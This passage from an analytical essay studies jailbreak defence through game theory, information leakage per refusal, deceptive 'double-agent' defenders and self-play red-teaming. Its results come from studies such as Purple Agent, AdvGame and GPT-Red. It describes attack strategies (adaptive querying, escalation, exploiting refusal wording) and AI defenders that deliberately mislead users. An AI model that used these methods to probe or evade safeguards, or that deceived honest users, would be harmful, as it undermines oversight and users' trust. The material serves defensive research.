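The argument assumes that the authorities can set the first penalty high enough and that they punish only the guilty. A chat company can't do either, because it can usually take no more from an attacker than his account, and some of the people it flags are honest. In the 20-message example, closing accounts at the first flag would punish 18% of honest users, compared with 0.1% at the third. Repeated flags are stronger evidence of guilt, so a company can penalize them more heavily with less risk of punishing an honest user.

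Penalties also cost money to impose. Shimshack and Ward (2019), who study the enforcement of the US Clean Water Act, point out that a threat costs a regulator relatively little if it seldom has to be carried out. This can favour strictness towards people who rarely offend, since a credible threat may be enough to deter them. But persistent attackers force a company to review and close one account after another. If they can replace each account for less than the company spends on closing it, the company may do better to spend its money on making new accounts harder to open.

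## What does each refusal teach the attacker?

The attacker learns from each refusal that a particular message failed, and sometimes gets a hint of why. He can still use this knowledge from a new account if the defender closes his current one. How much he learns depends on what the defender lets him see.

### How much a reply can reveal

Information theory measures in bits how much a reply reveals. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one was more likely. The entropy of a secret, written H, is roughly the number of bits needed to identify it. If the secret is equally likely to be any of a billion values, H is about 30.

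*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) uses these measures to analyse attackers who extract confidential data from a company's AI assistant over many turns. If each reply leaks at most b bits about the secret, the attacker needs at least H/b queries to learn all of it. The same bound applies when the secret is part of the defence itself, such as which topics a classifier flags. The table shows the bound for a 30-bit secret.

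| What the attacker sees | Most it can reveal per query | Fewest queries to learn the secret |
|---|---|---|
| The same refusal, whatever he asks | 0 bits | He never learns it |
| Only whether the defence blocked him | 1 bit | 30 |
| An answer, or a refusal that gives one of four reasons | 2.3 bits | 13 |
| A full reply in which one word, from a vocabulary of 100,000, depends on the secret | 16.6 bits | 2 |

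A defender that words all its refusals identically hides its reasons but still reveals that it blocked the request, so it belongs in the second row. Only a defender that refuses everything reveals nothing. Wording matters because, as Balashov and colleagues point out, the difference between declining to share something and claiming not to know it can show the attacker whether the model has the information.

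The figures in the table are upper limits. An attacker who expects to be blocked nine times out of ten learns only 0.47 bits on average from seeing whether he is. How much he learns also depends on which questions he asks. Suppose a classifier blocks one topic out of 1,024. Ten questions would find it if each could rule out half of the remaining topics, but asking about one topic at a time takes about 500 questions on average. The most informative questions may also be the most likely to trigger an alarm, so a careful attacker may settle for less informative ones.

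Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how much such leaks speed up attacks. They tested three kinds of attack, including jailbreaking, on seven models and varied what the attacker could see. When attackers saw only the answer, they needed about a thousand queries. Showing the probabilities behind the model's choice of words cut this to about a hundred, and showing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For attackers who adapted to the replies, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attackers who didn't adapt needed far more queries and gained little from the extra information.

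Kaneko and Baldwin also give a formula for the minimum number of queries,

log₂(1/ε)/I,

where ε is the chance of failure the attacker accepts and I is the number of bits leaked per query. This is a reasonable rule of thumb when each reply gives only a faint signal, but it can't be a true minimum. If a single reply settles a yes-or-no secret, I is 1 bit and one query is enough, yet for ε = 1% the formula gives almost seven. The H/b bound doesn't have this problem.

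Even a valid bound on learning the whole secret gives limited protection, because a jailbreaker seldom needs all of it. If one in ten candidate messages works, the attacker finds one after ten tries on average, long before they could map the classifier.

### Using a secret gives it away

The defender knows things about its own safeguards that the attacker doesn't, but acting on this knowledge may reveal it to him. The game theorists Aumann and Maschler studied this dilemma between 1966 and 1968 in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) gives their classic example as a pair of number tables, which can be read as a story about detectors.

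The defender has one strong detector. A coin toss at the start decides whether it covers route 1 or route 2, and only the defender learns the result. In each round, the attacker picks a route to use while the defender picks one to check. The defender scores 1 if it checks the route the attacker uses and the strong detector covers that route, and 0 otherwise. Afterwards the attacker sees which route the defender checked, but not the score.

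A defender that always uses its strong detector catches half the attacks in the first round. That check also reveals which route the detector covers, so the attacker takes the other route from then on, and the long-run catch rate falls to 0. A defender that ignores where its strong detector is and checks a route at random catches 1 attack in 4, because it checks the attacker's route half the time and the strong detector covers that route half the time. The rate stays at 1 in 4 because the attacker learns nothing from these checks.

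Perhaps the defender could do better by giving away a little. Let p be the probability, in the attacker's eyes, that the strong detector covers route 1. If the defender ignores its secret and checks route 1 with probability x, it catches an attack on route 1 with probability xp and one on route 2 with probability (1 − x)(1 − p). The two are equal when x = 1 − p, so the defender can guarantee

u(p) = p(1 − p).

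At p = ½, u is ¼. Now suppose the defender's first move shifts p to either ¾ or ¼, with equal probability. At both beliefs u is only 3/16, so the leak has made things worse.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all zero-sum games in which one side knows which of several games the players are repeating and both sides see each other's moves. The long-run value is the concave envelope of u, the lowest curve that never dips below u and never bends upwards:

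cav u(p) = the largest average of u over any set of beliefs whose own average is p.

Bayes' rule requires the attacker's possible beliefs to average to p, so evidence that might raise the attacker's suspicion must be balanced by evidence that might lower it. In the detector game, u is a single concave hump, so its envelope is u itself and the defender does best by hiding the secret.

The informed player reaches the envelope with one lottery. It picks its first signal with odds that depend on the secret, which splits the opponent's belief as required, and then ignores the secret. It can't do better in the long run, because the opponent's belief is a probability between 0 and 1 and can't keep changing by large amounts forever. Once the belief has nearly settled, the informed player is in effect no longer using its secret, so it gets at most u at that belief.

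### Short games, and secrets not worth keeping

A secret is worth more when the game has few rounds. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, calculated the value of the same game for different lengths. In terms of detectors, the defender's best average catch rate is 50% for one round, 37.5% for two, 33.3% for three and 30.7% for five, and it approaches 25% as the number of rounds grows. In the two- and three-round games, the defender should hide the secret until the last round and then use it. Renault's general bound implies that over T rounds the average can exceed 25% by at most 1/√T.

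Blocking an account at its third flag shortens the game, which makes it safer for the defender to use its best detector from the start, unless the attacker can return with a new account.

People find it hard to avoid using secret information. Jacquemet and Koessler had 33 pairs play this game for money in a Strasbourg laboratory. On the same scale, the informed players scored 31.4% in two-round games and 26.5% in five-round games, below the best possible results. They used their information too openly, though they still did better than players who had none. Security engineers may be similarly tempted to use their best tool every time.

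In other games the defender should use its secret freely. Suppose one of its two detectors, A and B, is broken, and only the defender knows which. If A is broken, it misses attacks of type 1. If B is broken, it misses attacks of type 2. The defender loses 1 whenever it runs the broken detector against the type it misses. Running the working detector every time shows the attacker which one is broken, but he can't use this, and the defender never loses. To hide the secret, the defender would have to run the broken detector half the time, losing ¼ per round on average. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which bends upwards, and its envelope is 0 everywhere.

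Partially revealing the secret can also be the best policy. Renault describes a game with two possible states in which the informed player can guarantee a long-run payoff of only 0 by either fully hiding or fully revealing the state. The player can guarantee 1 by committing to one row of the table with probability ¾ in the first state and ¼ in the second. The opponent then leans towards the true state but is never sure enough to exploit it.

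### What the attacker sees after each attempt

The 25% catch rate assumes that the attacker never learns whether the detector caught him, which is seldom true for chat models. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) treats games in which the uninformed player sees only signals of what happened. What counts as hiding a secret then depends on those signals, and this changes the result of the detector game completely.

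| What the attacker sees | Best long-run catch rate |
|---|---|
| Which route the defender checked | 25% |
| Whether the detector caught him | 0% |
| Neither | 50% |

If the attacker can see when he is caught, he learns from the first catch which route to avoid, so he is caught at most once, whatever the defender does. If he sees neither checks nor catches, the defender can use the strong detector in every round and catch half of all attacks indefinitely.

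The defender could also move the detector from time to time. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) contrasts fixed secrets, where the informed player can do all its revealing in the first round, with secrets that change during play. In the example, because catches are visible, the defender still gets at most one catch per attacker between moves, so moving the detector daily does little against someone who makes a hundred attempts a day.

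These results apply to an attacker whose successes add up. An attacker who wants only one success can try both routes, since the strong detector covers only one. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) proves that the informed player can still guarantee the concave envelope under some payoffs other than long-run averages, although the two sides' guarantees may then differ, leaving the game without a value. But the proof concerns payoffs that no finite number of rounds can change, so it doesn't cover an attacker who succeeds by getting a single recipe on turn four.

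### Answers meant to mislead

Attackers notice when they don't get what they asked for, so neither a refusal nor a polite redirection hides that the defender has caught them. To hide that, the defender has to give them something that looks like success.

Suppose 10% of attempts get real help. If the defender refuses the rest, the attacker knows that every answer he gets is real. If the defender gives false answers instead, only one answer in ten is real, and the attacker can't tell which as long as the false ones are convincing. This remains true even if he knows about the practice, so the defender doesn't need to keep the policy secret.

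In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this with what they call a double-agent defender. In each of 300 invented scenarios, an attacker tries to learn a private fact, such as which team an employee works in. Both sides know all the possible answers. In the hard scenarios, which make up about two thirds of the test set, the attacker also knows part of the truth and can use it to catch a lie. The attacker, played by Gemini 3 Flash, keeps a trust score and leaves when it reaches zero. The defender succeeds only if the attacker ends the conversation convinced of something false and has learned nothing new that is true. The researchers trained on 225 scenarios and ran two conversations on each of the other 75.

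| Defender | Fooled the attacker, hard scenarios | Fooled the attacker, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to refuse | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to mislead | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to work out what the attacker believes | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, same instructions | 26.7% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, same instructions | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to fool attackers and track their beliefs | 42.4% | 51.3% |

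A refusal can keep a secret perfectly without fooling anyone, so its low fooling rate doesn't measure how safe it is. When one of the other defenders fails to fool the attacker, the attacker may have spotted the lie or learned part of the truth. Revealing part of the truth is worse than refusing, but the fooling rate counts both failures the same way.

Training helped a small model outperform much larger ones in the hard scenarios, but it still failed more often than not. Its success rate in those scenarios fell to 31.2% against an attacker who cross-examined it and to 34.4% against one who pretended to know more than he did. Another copy of the model, trained against the bluffing attacker, also succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

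The main difficulty was guessing what the attacker already knew. When Xiao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro this information, it fooled the attacker in 99.3% of all scenarios, up from 58.7% in a comparable run. In an early version where the attacker had no list of possible answers to check against, it succeeded every time. False answers should therefore work best where checking is slow or expensive, and less well for requests such as computer programs, which the attacker can run. The experiment also didn't let attackers open a second session, ask again and compare the answers, as an attacker who knew that defenders might give false answers surely would.

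### What a false answer does to an honest user

Xiao and colleagues assume every user is hostile. They suggest switching the double agent on only after a separate classifier has flagged someone, and take no position on whether models should mislead anyone. But classifiers flag honest people too, and a wrong flag does more harm when the model lies than when it refuses. A nurse who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who is given a plausible but wrong dose may use it. She also has no reason to appeal, because she doesn't know the system has misjudged her.

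The threshold rule for refusals extends to this choice. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is malicious, d the damage a false answer does to an honest user compared with a refusal, and g the harm it prevents when the user is an attacker, again compared with a refusal. The defender should mislead only if pg > (1 − p)d, or

p > d/(d + g).

A refusal already withholds the dangerous help, so g counts only the later attempts that the attacker gives up because he thinks he has succeeded. With invented values of d = 10b and g = 100b, where b is the benefit of answering an honest user, the defender needs to be at least 9% sure of malice before misleading someone, about ninety times the earlier threshold for refusing. If 0.05% of sessions are malicious and SafeDream, the early-warning system discussed above, keeps its test error rates, only about 0.6% of the people it flags are attackers,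 so misleading everyone it flags would do far more harm than good.

Deliberately false answers also harm honest users whom no classifier ever flags. Once people know that a service sometimes gives such answers, they have reason to doubt everything it says on sensitive subjects. A wrong recipe can also injure the attacker or people nearby. These harms make deliberate falsehood hard to defend for a general chat service, though it may suit a decoy system that no honest user has any reason to visit.

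A defender can reveal less without lying. It can give the same refusal for every blocked request, leave out which message it flagged, or answer in general terms. These measures also affect honest users, who can't rephrase a question or contest a decision if they don't know what went wrong.

### Should the company publish its defence?

Security specialists have long distrusted "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883, the cryptographer Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained the system. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gives the first formal model of this view.

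In the model, people search for flaws in open and closed systems. Well-meaning searchers report them so that the owner can fix them, while malicious ones exploit them. Searching an open system is free and searching a closed one costs k. Whoever finds the flaw first wins, and the chance of being first depends on skill. Winning is usually worth more to malicious searchers.

The cost of examining a closed system, k, then deters well-meaning searchers more than malicious ones. Suppose k = 4 and a flaw is worth 10 to a malicious searcher and 3 to a well-meaning one. The well-meaning searcher would lose 1 by examining the closed system even if he were certain to win, while the malicious one could gain 6. Park and Park prove that, with enough searchers and sufficiently larger top rewards for malicious ones, closed systems are more likely than open ones to have a malicious first finder. The number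 of searchers needn't be huge, since with an average of five per system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 0.7%. In the version with two searchers, the result can fail if k is more than half of what the flaw is worth to a malicious searcher, because the closed system may then not be worth examining for anyone.

Some of this applies to chat models. Many people look for failures in them, and ordinary users find others by chance. A company that closes testers' accounts makes it harder for well-meaning people to search. Reports from outsiders do lead to repairs, as when Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of the Amazon researchers' finding.

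The assumption that the first finder wins fits jailbreaks less well. An owner who finds a flaw in ordinary software first can close it before anyone exploits it. Testers keep breaking chat models, so an attacker may still have many other ways in after one repair. He can also use a technique that someone else has reported until the defender blocks it. Park and Park do not model what happens after discovery, but much of the harm from jailbreaks occurs then.

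In the model, openness also covers both documenting how a system works and welcoming outside testers, for example by paying for reports and promising not to sue. The argument for welcoming testers is strong, and a company can do so without publishing its classifiers' current settings. In the detector game, publishing the strong detector's position would cut the catch rate from 25% to 0, while in the game with the broken detector, publishing which one is broken would change nothing. A company can therefore announce its penalties, its odds of checking and the weaknesses it has repaired, while withholding information about gaps that attackers could still exploit.

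The company can also show those gaps to testers it has vetted. In Park and Park's model, a closed system is equally hard for everyone to examine, which is why the difficulty deters well-meaning searchers most. Vetted access makes examination easier only for them, as long as the company chooses its testers well and they don't leak what they see.

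## How have defenders built from the game performed in tests?

The game tree of a real conversation is far too large to solve, so researchers have built defenders that approximate a solution. Some search for attacks close to the current conversation and block them in advance. Others learn to defend by playing against an attacking model that is also learning.

### Looking for attacks before they arrive

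Han and Zhu call their defender the Purple Agent because it combines the attacking work of a red team with the defensive work of a blue team. It searches using a rapidly-exploring random tree, a robotics method that finds a route for a robot by growing branches into unexplored space. Here the space consists of possible messages, and the distance between two messages reflects how much they differ in meaning.

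The agent keeps one list of messages that have already caused a jailbreak and another of messages that would cause one. To fill the second list, it generates possible follow-ups each time the model answers safely or redirects the user, tries them on the model in private, and records those that succeed. It blocks any new message within a distance of 0.35 of an entry in either list. This distance corresponds to a cosine similarity (a common measure of likeness, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.94, so the agent blocks only messages very close in meaning to one known to cause a jailbreak.

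Han and Zhu used a search program as the attacker and ran it for 50, 100 or 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3. The baseline version explored evenly, while a stronger version concentrated on directions that had produced jailbreaks. The table gives the average number of jailbreaks over five runs.

| Rounds | Baseline search, no defence | Baseline search, Purple Agent | Stronger search, no defence | Stronger search, Purple Agent |
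|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.6 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 79.0 | 39.4 |

The agent prevents about three quarters of the baseline search's jailbreaks at every budget, but the share it prevents against the stronger search falls from 71% at 50 rounds to 50% at 200.

The results on other models are weaker. With the stronger search and 100 rounds, the average fell from 31.0 to 18.0 on Qwen-Plus, from 36.0 to 23.4 on Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B. The drop on Llama is about as large as the typical variation between runs, so five runs are too few to show that the agent helped there.

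These counts also overstate how well the defence would work against an attacker who needs only one success. On DeepSeek-V3, he could still expect four or five within 50 rounds. Suppose he finds a message that works, and ten close paraphrases of it would work too. Without the agent he can collect eleven jailbreaks, and with it only one. That is a drop of 91%, but he gets the forbidden help either way. Some of the measured drop may come from blocking such paraphrases, because the jailbreaks in the undefended runs formed dense clusters of similar messages. The number of rounds before the first jailbreak would be a more useful measure.

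### A condition that successful attacks also meet

Han and Zhu explain the agent's effect through their local ε-equilibrium. With v for the success of the current message (1 for a jailbreak, 0 otherwise) and v̄ for the average success of nearby messages, the condition is

v̄ ≤ v + ε.

If the current message has just caused a jailbreak, v is 1 and the condition always holds, because an average success rate can't exceed 1. Han and Zhu exclude this case by hand, classing it as an error by the defender. They have to because the condition covers only whether the attacker could do better. In an equilibrium the defender must also have no better option, and here it could have blocked the message.

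Once they exclude successful attacks, v is always 0 and the condition becomes v̄ ≤ ε, which means that few nearby messages succeed. This is useful to know, but it only limits the attack success rate in one neighbourhood, and a defender that refuses everything meets it with ε = 0.

As evidence that the agent reaches this state, they plot the jailbreaks by meaning. The jailbreaks form dense clusters in the undefended runs but are scattered in the defended ones, which they call a "geometric certificate" of equilibrium. But the blocking rule would thin out the clusters even if the model were as vulnerable as before. Once a message has succeeded, nothing within 0.35 of it reaches the model, so no two recorded jailbreaks can be closer than that. Sampling new messages just outside the blocked zones would be a better test.

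The experiments included no honest users, so the number of legitimate questions inside the zones is unknown. The attacker was the same search program with and without the defence. It learned from the replies, but nobody redesigned it to get around the blocking rule. Nasr and colleagues' tailored attacks beat most of the defences they tested, so the Purple Agent's results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

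### Learning from an opponent

Self-play training changes the model itself. After each conversation between an attacking model and a defending model, a third model scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker and defender more likely to repeat whatever earned them high scores. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new approaches, which the defender then trains against.

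La Malfa and colleagues trained three open models this way on three-turn conversations. They left each original model unchanged and added two small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, one for attacking and one for defending. The judge scored how far the attack had progressed after each reply and gave a final verdict, so the attacker could learn from attempts that only partly worked.

The next table shows how the trained defenders did against the original, untrained attacker, averaged over three saved versions of each defender. The held-out requests come from the same collection as the training requests. WildJailbreak is a separate collection that the researchers didn't use for training.

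| Model | Test requests | Attack success, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Held-out | 17.0% → 7.7% | 0% → 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | WildJailbreak | 15.4% → 7.3% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Held-out | 63.0% → 48.5% | 0% → 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | WildJailbreak | 42.1% → 36.2% | 0.1% → 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Held-out | 7.5% → 4.6% | 0% → 5.0% |

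La Malfa and colleagues also report large gains on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They treat these requests as unseen by the models in the main text, but report in an appendix that 475 of them were in the training data. WildJailbreak therefore better measures performance on unfamiliar requests.

On WildJailbreak, training raised Gemma's refusals of harmless requests by more than it lowered the success rate of attacks. Pfister and colleagues' score combines these two changes by weighing attackers stopped against honest sessions left unblocked. By that score, training improves Qwen if the weight on usefulness, λ, is below 0.60, and Gemma if it is below 0.36. In the earlier example with 0.05% malicious sessions and h = 1000b, λ was about 0.67, so both trained models would score worse than the originals. Ordinary users might get fewer wrong refusals than these test requests did, which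 would favour training. Gemma's refusal rate also varied widely between saved versions, so a developer could pick one that is better than average.

The timing of the refusals suggests that the defenders learned different things. On WildJailbreak, one trained version of Qwen refused 42% of the attacker's opening messages, up from 27%. Opening messages have no history before them, so Qwen had become stricter in general. A trained version of Gemma refused slightly fewer opening messages (2%, down from 3%) but 22% of third messages, up from 7%. That is closer to how the watchman, the running summary described earlier, would behave, since it refuses only once the messages together amount to a harmful request.

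A trained defender should also hold up against a trained attacker. La Malfa and colleagues tested all four pairings of trained and untrained attackers and defenders on AdvBench and WildJailbreak combined, using their strongest version of Qwen.

| | Original defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

The trained defender roughly halves the success rate of either attacker. But one of these attackers was trained alongside the defender, so the defender had already been trained against its style of attack.

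Results were less encouraging against Crescendo, a published method of gradual escalation, which the researchers tested with up to ten successful steps per conversation. Training lowered Gemma's failure rate from 73% to 61% but barely changed Qwen's (28% to 27%) or DeepSeek's (6.5% to 5.8%). The same training had halved Qwen's failures against attacks split into harmless-looking parts, but it gave Qwen no measurable protection against escalation.

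### One model in both roles, or two

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trains one model as both attacker and defender in a game of one message and one reply. The two roles' main rewards are exactly opposed. On Qwen2.5-14B, the method cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's ready-made attacks from 74.2% to 37.2%, while the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks cut the success rate only to 50.5%, so practising against an attacker that also learns helped.

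Self-RedTeam's gains were smaller against an automated attacker that plans over several turns and adapts to the replies. The attacker's success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the smallest of three Qwen models, from 88% to 80% on the middle one and from 76% to 66% on the largest. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which probably limits what the models learn about longer conversations.

Using one model for both roles can also cause conflict in training, because an update that improves the attacker may undo one that improves the defender. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, an earlier method from a team that overlaps with La Malfa and colleagues, avoids this by giving each role its own adapter, and the three-model experiment extends it to several turns. When they measured the conflict in a shared version of Qwen, the two roles' updates opposed each other in 66% of conversations with harmful goals,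 compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the conflict was weak, and applying both updates at once cancelled less than 1% of their combined strength, measured by its square. Because the loss was so small, it is unclear how much safer separate adapters make the defender.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses separate models for the attacker and defender and drops the zero-sum assumption. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad answer to any request but useless to an attacker. The method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with harmful requests and when it refuses or evades harmless ones. The attacker therefore learns to make the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones and vice versa.

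The paper compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench is another collection of harmful requests.

| Measure | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Success of fixed attacks, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Success of an adaptive attack in readable text (PAIR) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Success of an adaptive attack that uses the model's internals (GCG) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
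| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame did far better against readable attacks, which it was built to resist, but no better against the attack that uses the model's internals. Its drawback was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although the model answered slightly more requests in another test of needless refusals.

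The paper's comparisons suggest that these gains came more from how the defender learned than from the change of game. A version with separate models and the new rewards, but with a judge that gives each reply a numerical score, let through 14.9% of the HarmBench attacks, not far below Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. The full method asks the judge which of two replies is better, and it generates practice conversations with a running average of recent versions of each model. Replacing the paired comparisons with separate scores raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5% to 30.8%, and dropping the running average raised it to 49.5%. Keeping the attacker from improving raised it only to 16.6%, so in this experiment a learning attacker helped, but less than either of those training choices.

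### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of defenders. Training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red works mainly on prompt injection and has trained less on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks.

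The attacker could query a defender repeatedly before submitting its final attempt. In a test with an untrained attacker, queries that built on earlier replies worked better than the same number of independent tries. When the attack was hidden in material such as a web page, the defender had to resist it and finish the user's task to earn its reward, so it couldn't earn the reward by refusing everything.

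In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but against nine defenders it learned to probe each for its own weaknesses. An attack that worked on one defender didn't always work on the others. Wallace and colleagues also found in smaller controlled experiments that defenders facing a learning attacker became more robust than those facing a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could query them first.

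OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. That is a strong result for a single attempt, but if each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of one class of attack that GPT-Red had discovered, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1. To test how well the training generalized, Wallace and colleagues excluded some material from it, including the strongest half of a set of attacks and all tasks in which the model writes software on its own. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests on the excluded material. These rates are low partly because the researchers chose attacks that had worked before, but they suggest that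 unfamiliar attacks are much more likely to succeed than the roughly 4% success rate for the first class of attack would imply.

GPT-5.6 had also learned from GPT-Red's attacks before the test, whereas GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still adjust to GPT-5.6's replies during the test, but retraining it against GPT-5.6 would make the test harder.

### What convergence says about equilibrium

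Training has converged when further training barely changes the players or their scores. Equilibrium is a stricter condition, in which neither player has a better strategy available, including strategies that neither has tried.

The difference matters because the safety guarantees apply to the equilibrium. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves that at a Nash equilibrium of its zero-sum game, the defender replies safely to every message. If some message drew a harmful reply, the attacker could always send it, and the defender would get the lowest possible payoff, −1. The defender could do better by refusing everything, which would give it at least 0, so the pair couldn't be in equilibrium. The paper states that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

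The proof also assumes that each message gets a fixed reply, whereas a chat model usually picks its words partly at random. With random replies, an equilibrium limits only the average payoff. For example, in a game with an equilibrium value of 0.5 to the defender, a message might get an excellent reply (worth 1) 80% of the time and a harmful one (worth −1) 20% of the time. The average is 0.6, so an attacker who cares about the average has no reason to send the message, and the defender has no reason to change its replies. But an attacker who wants just one harmful reply could still get it within a few tries.

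Training may also cycle. In the invented game with two checks and two attacks, if the players take turns switching to the best response to the other's last choice, the attacker's success rate goes from 50% to 20%, 40%, 10% and back to 50%. A developer who stops right after the defender has switched will measure 20% or 10%, but the next attacker to adapt will get 40% or 50%, respectively. In the training curves in Wallace and colleagues, attack success similarly drops when the defender learns to stop one approach and recovers when the attacker finds another.

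Even steady scores can be misleading, because they are measured against the attacker used in training. During Self-RedTeam's training, the share of safe replies settled near 100%. Yet when the researchers ran PAIR against three of the finished Qwen models, it succeeded on 11% to 19% of harmful requests. PAIR's final attempts are single messages that the training attacker could also have sent, so training had not reached the safe equilibrium in the theorem.

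*Adversarial Policies* (2019) found the same problem in simulated robot games. The players had trained through self-play to withstand opponents, but new opponents trained specifically against them won by confusing them, without being strong players in general. Because the new opponents lowered the original players' win rate, the original pairs can't have been in equilibrium. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) also found weaknesses in self-play agents in two simple games, though in one game the attack worked only when the players could communicate. These weaknesses arise partly because training improves a model in small steps and can stop where no small change helps, even if a very different strategy would do better.

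*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* shows that its game has exactly one equilibrium, but only in an idealised version where the defender can adjust its reply to each message without affecting its replies to others. The best reply to a message then doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the attacker only chooses which messages the defender trains on. The argument also holds only if each message reveals whether the request behind it is harmful. If an attacker and an honest user can send the same message, the best reply depends on how often each of them sends it.

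The reward used in training may also belong to a slightly different game from the zero-sum one. La Malfa and colleagues penalized the attacker for posing no real threat, so the attacker's and defender's rewards don't sum to zero. They calculate that even an exact equilibrium of the training game could leave a player up to 0.5 points short of its best response in the zero-sum version, where harmful progress is worth at most 1.5 points.

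A developer can test for equilibrium by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker does better than the old one, the old pair wasn't in equilibrium. If it does no better, the test is inconclusive, because the defender may be strong or the new attacker may be weak. Wallace and colleagues ran a related comparison, testing attackers against defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender. That counts against pure circling, in which an attacker would become less effective against older defenders. It also means the earlier pairs weren't in equilibrium, since further training produced a stronger attacker.

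## What should an evaluation measure when the attacker adapts?

Training a new attacker against a frozen defender tests for equilibrium, but it also resembles what happens after a product is released. The company settles on a refusal policy, and attackers then look for whatever beats it. The policy is therefore only as secure as its performance against a best response, and an evaluation should try to approximate that performance.

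### A red team finds a lower bound

Let S(π, σ) be the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves with strategy σ against the policy π. If B is his budget, the number the company needs is

V(π, B) = the maximum of S(π, σ) over all strategies σ that fit within B.

A red team can try only some of these strategies. If it achieves 30% of its goals, V is at least 30%. If it achieves none, the test shows only that V is at least 0, which is always true.

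If n independent attempts by one attack method all fail, that method's chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups. It broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but 15,000 attacks got nothing past a filter that checked each reply before the user saw it. If those attacks had been independent, this attacker's chance of success per attack would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, though an attacker using a different method might still get through.

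Lower bounds on attackers' success don't show which of two defences is stronger. If a red team achieves 10% of its goals against one defence and 20% against another, the first may still be weaker, because the team may have missed that defence's main vulnerability.

Upper bounds have to come from the design of a defence. Nasr and colleagues excluded some defences from their search tests because attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences fix an AI agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. Such designs suit only a limited set of tasks, and they help little against jailbreaks, where the harm lies in the answer itself rather than in an action that a program could forbid.

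The benign refusal rate is easier to measure than V. It is an average over people who aren't searching for the policy's weak points, so a representative sample gives a good estimate. Because V is a maximum, a random sample of attacks can underestimate it by any amount.

### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues' attacks all repeat a loop of proposing a message, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. They used four versions of this loop. The first uses the model's internals to calculate changes, the second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third has a language model rewrite earlier attempts. In the fourth, people devised the attacks in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team picked the methods it thought most likely to succeed.

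Only two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks, and the contest covered only prompt injection, so the evidence on jailbreaks is thinner than the headline result suggests. The reinforcement-learning attacker still achieved nearly all its goals against one of these two defences and all of them against the other.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The search attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

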